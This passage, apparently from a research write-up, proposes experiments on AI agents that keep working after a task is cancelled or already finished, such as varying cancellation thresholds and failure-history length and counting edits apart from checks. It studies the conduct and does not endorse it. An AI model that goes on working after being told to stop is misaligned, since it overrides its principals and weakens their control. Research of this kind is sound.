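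Two additions would address the problems described above. The first is to cancel the task at 142 milliseconds in some runs and at 158 or 220 in others. If agents stop at 142 but keep working at 158, an unmet target is probably driving the work after cancellation. If they keep working at 158 but stop at 220, closeness to success matters more than the size of the error. The second is to give agents the same finished program with a history of either 5 or 50 failed attempts. If agents do more work after completion when the history is longer, that would suggest something like windup or self-imitation, and clearing the history should then remove the extra work.

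About 100 continuations per condition would be a reasonable start, since the study of Qwen's early quitting could detect differences of about 19 percentage points with that many. The researchers would need several saved runs and several kinds of task, because continuations of one run share its peculiarities. They should also count edits separately from checks, because an agent that runs the benchmark ten more times may only be uncertain of the result. If it has proof of success and still rewrites the program to save another millisecond, that is harder to explain without an open-ended objective or a strong habit of optimizing.
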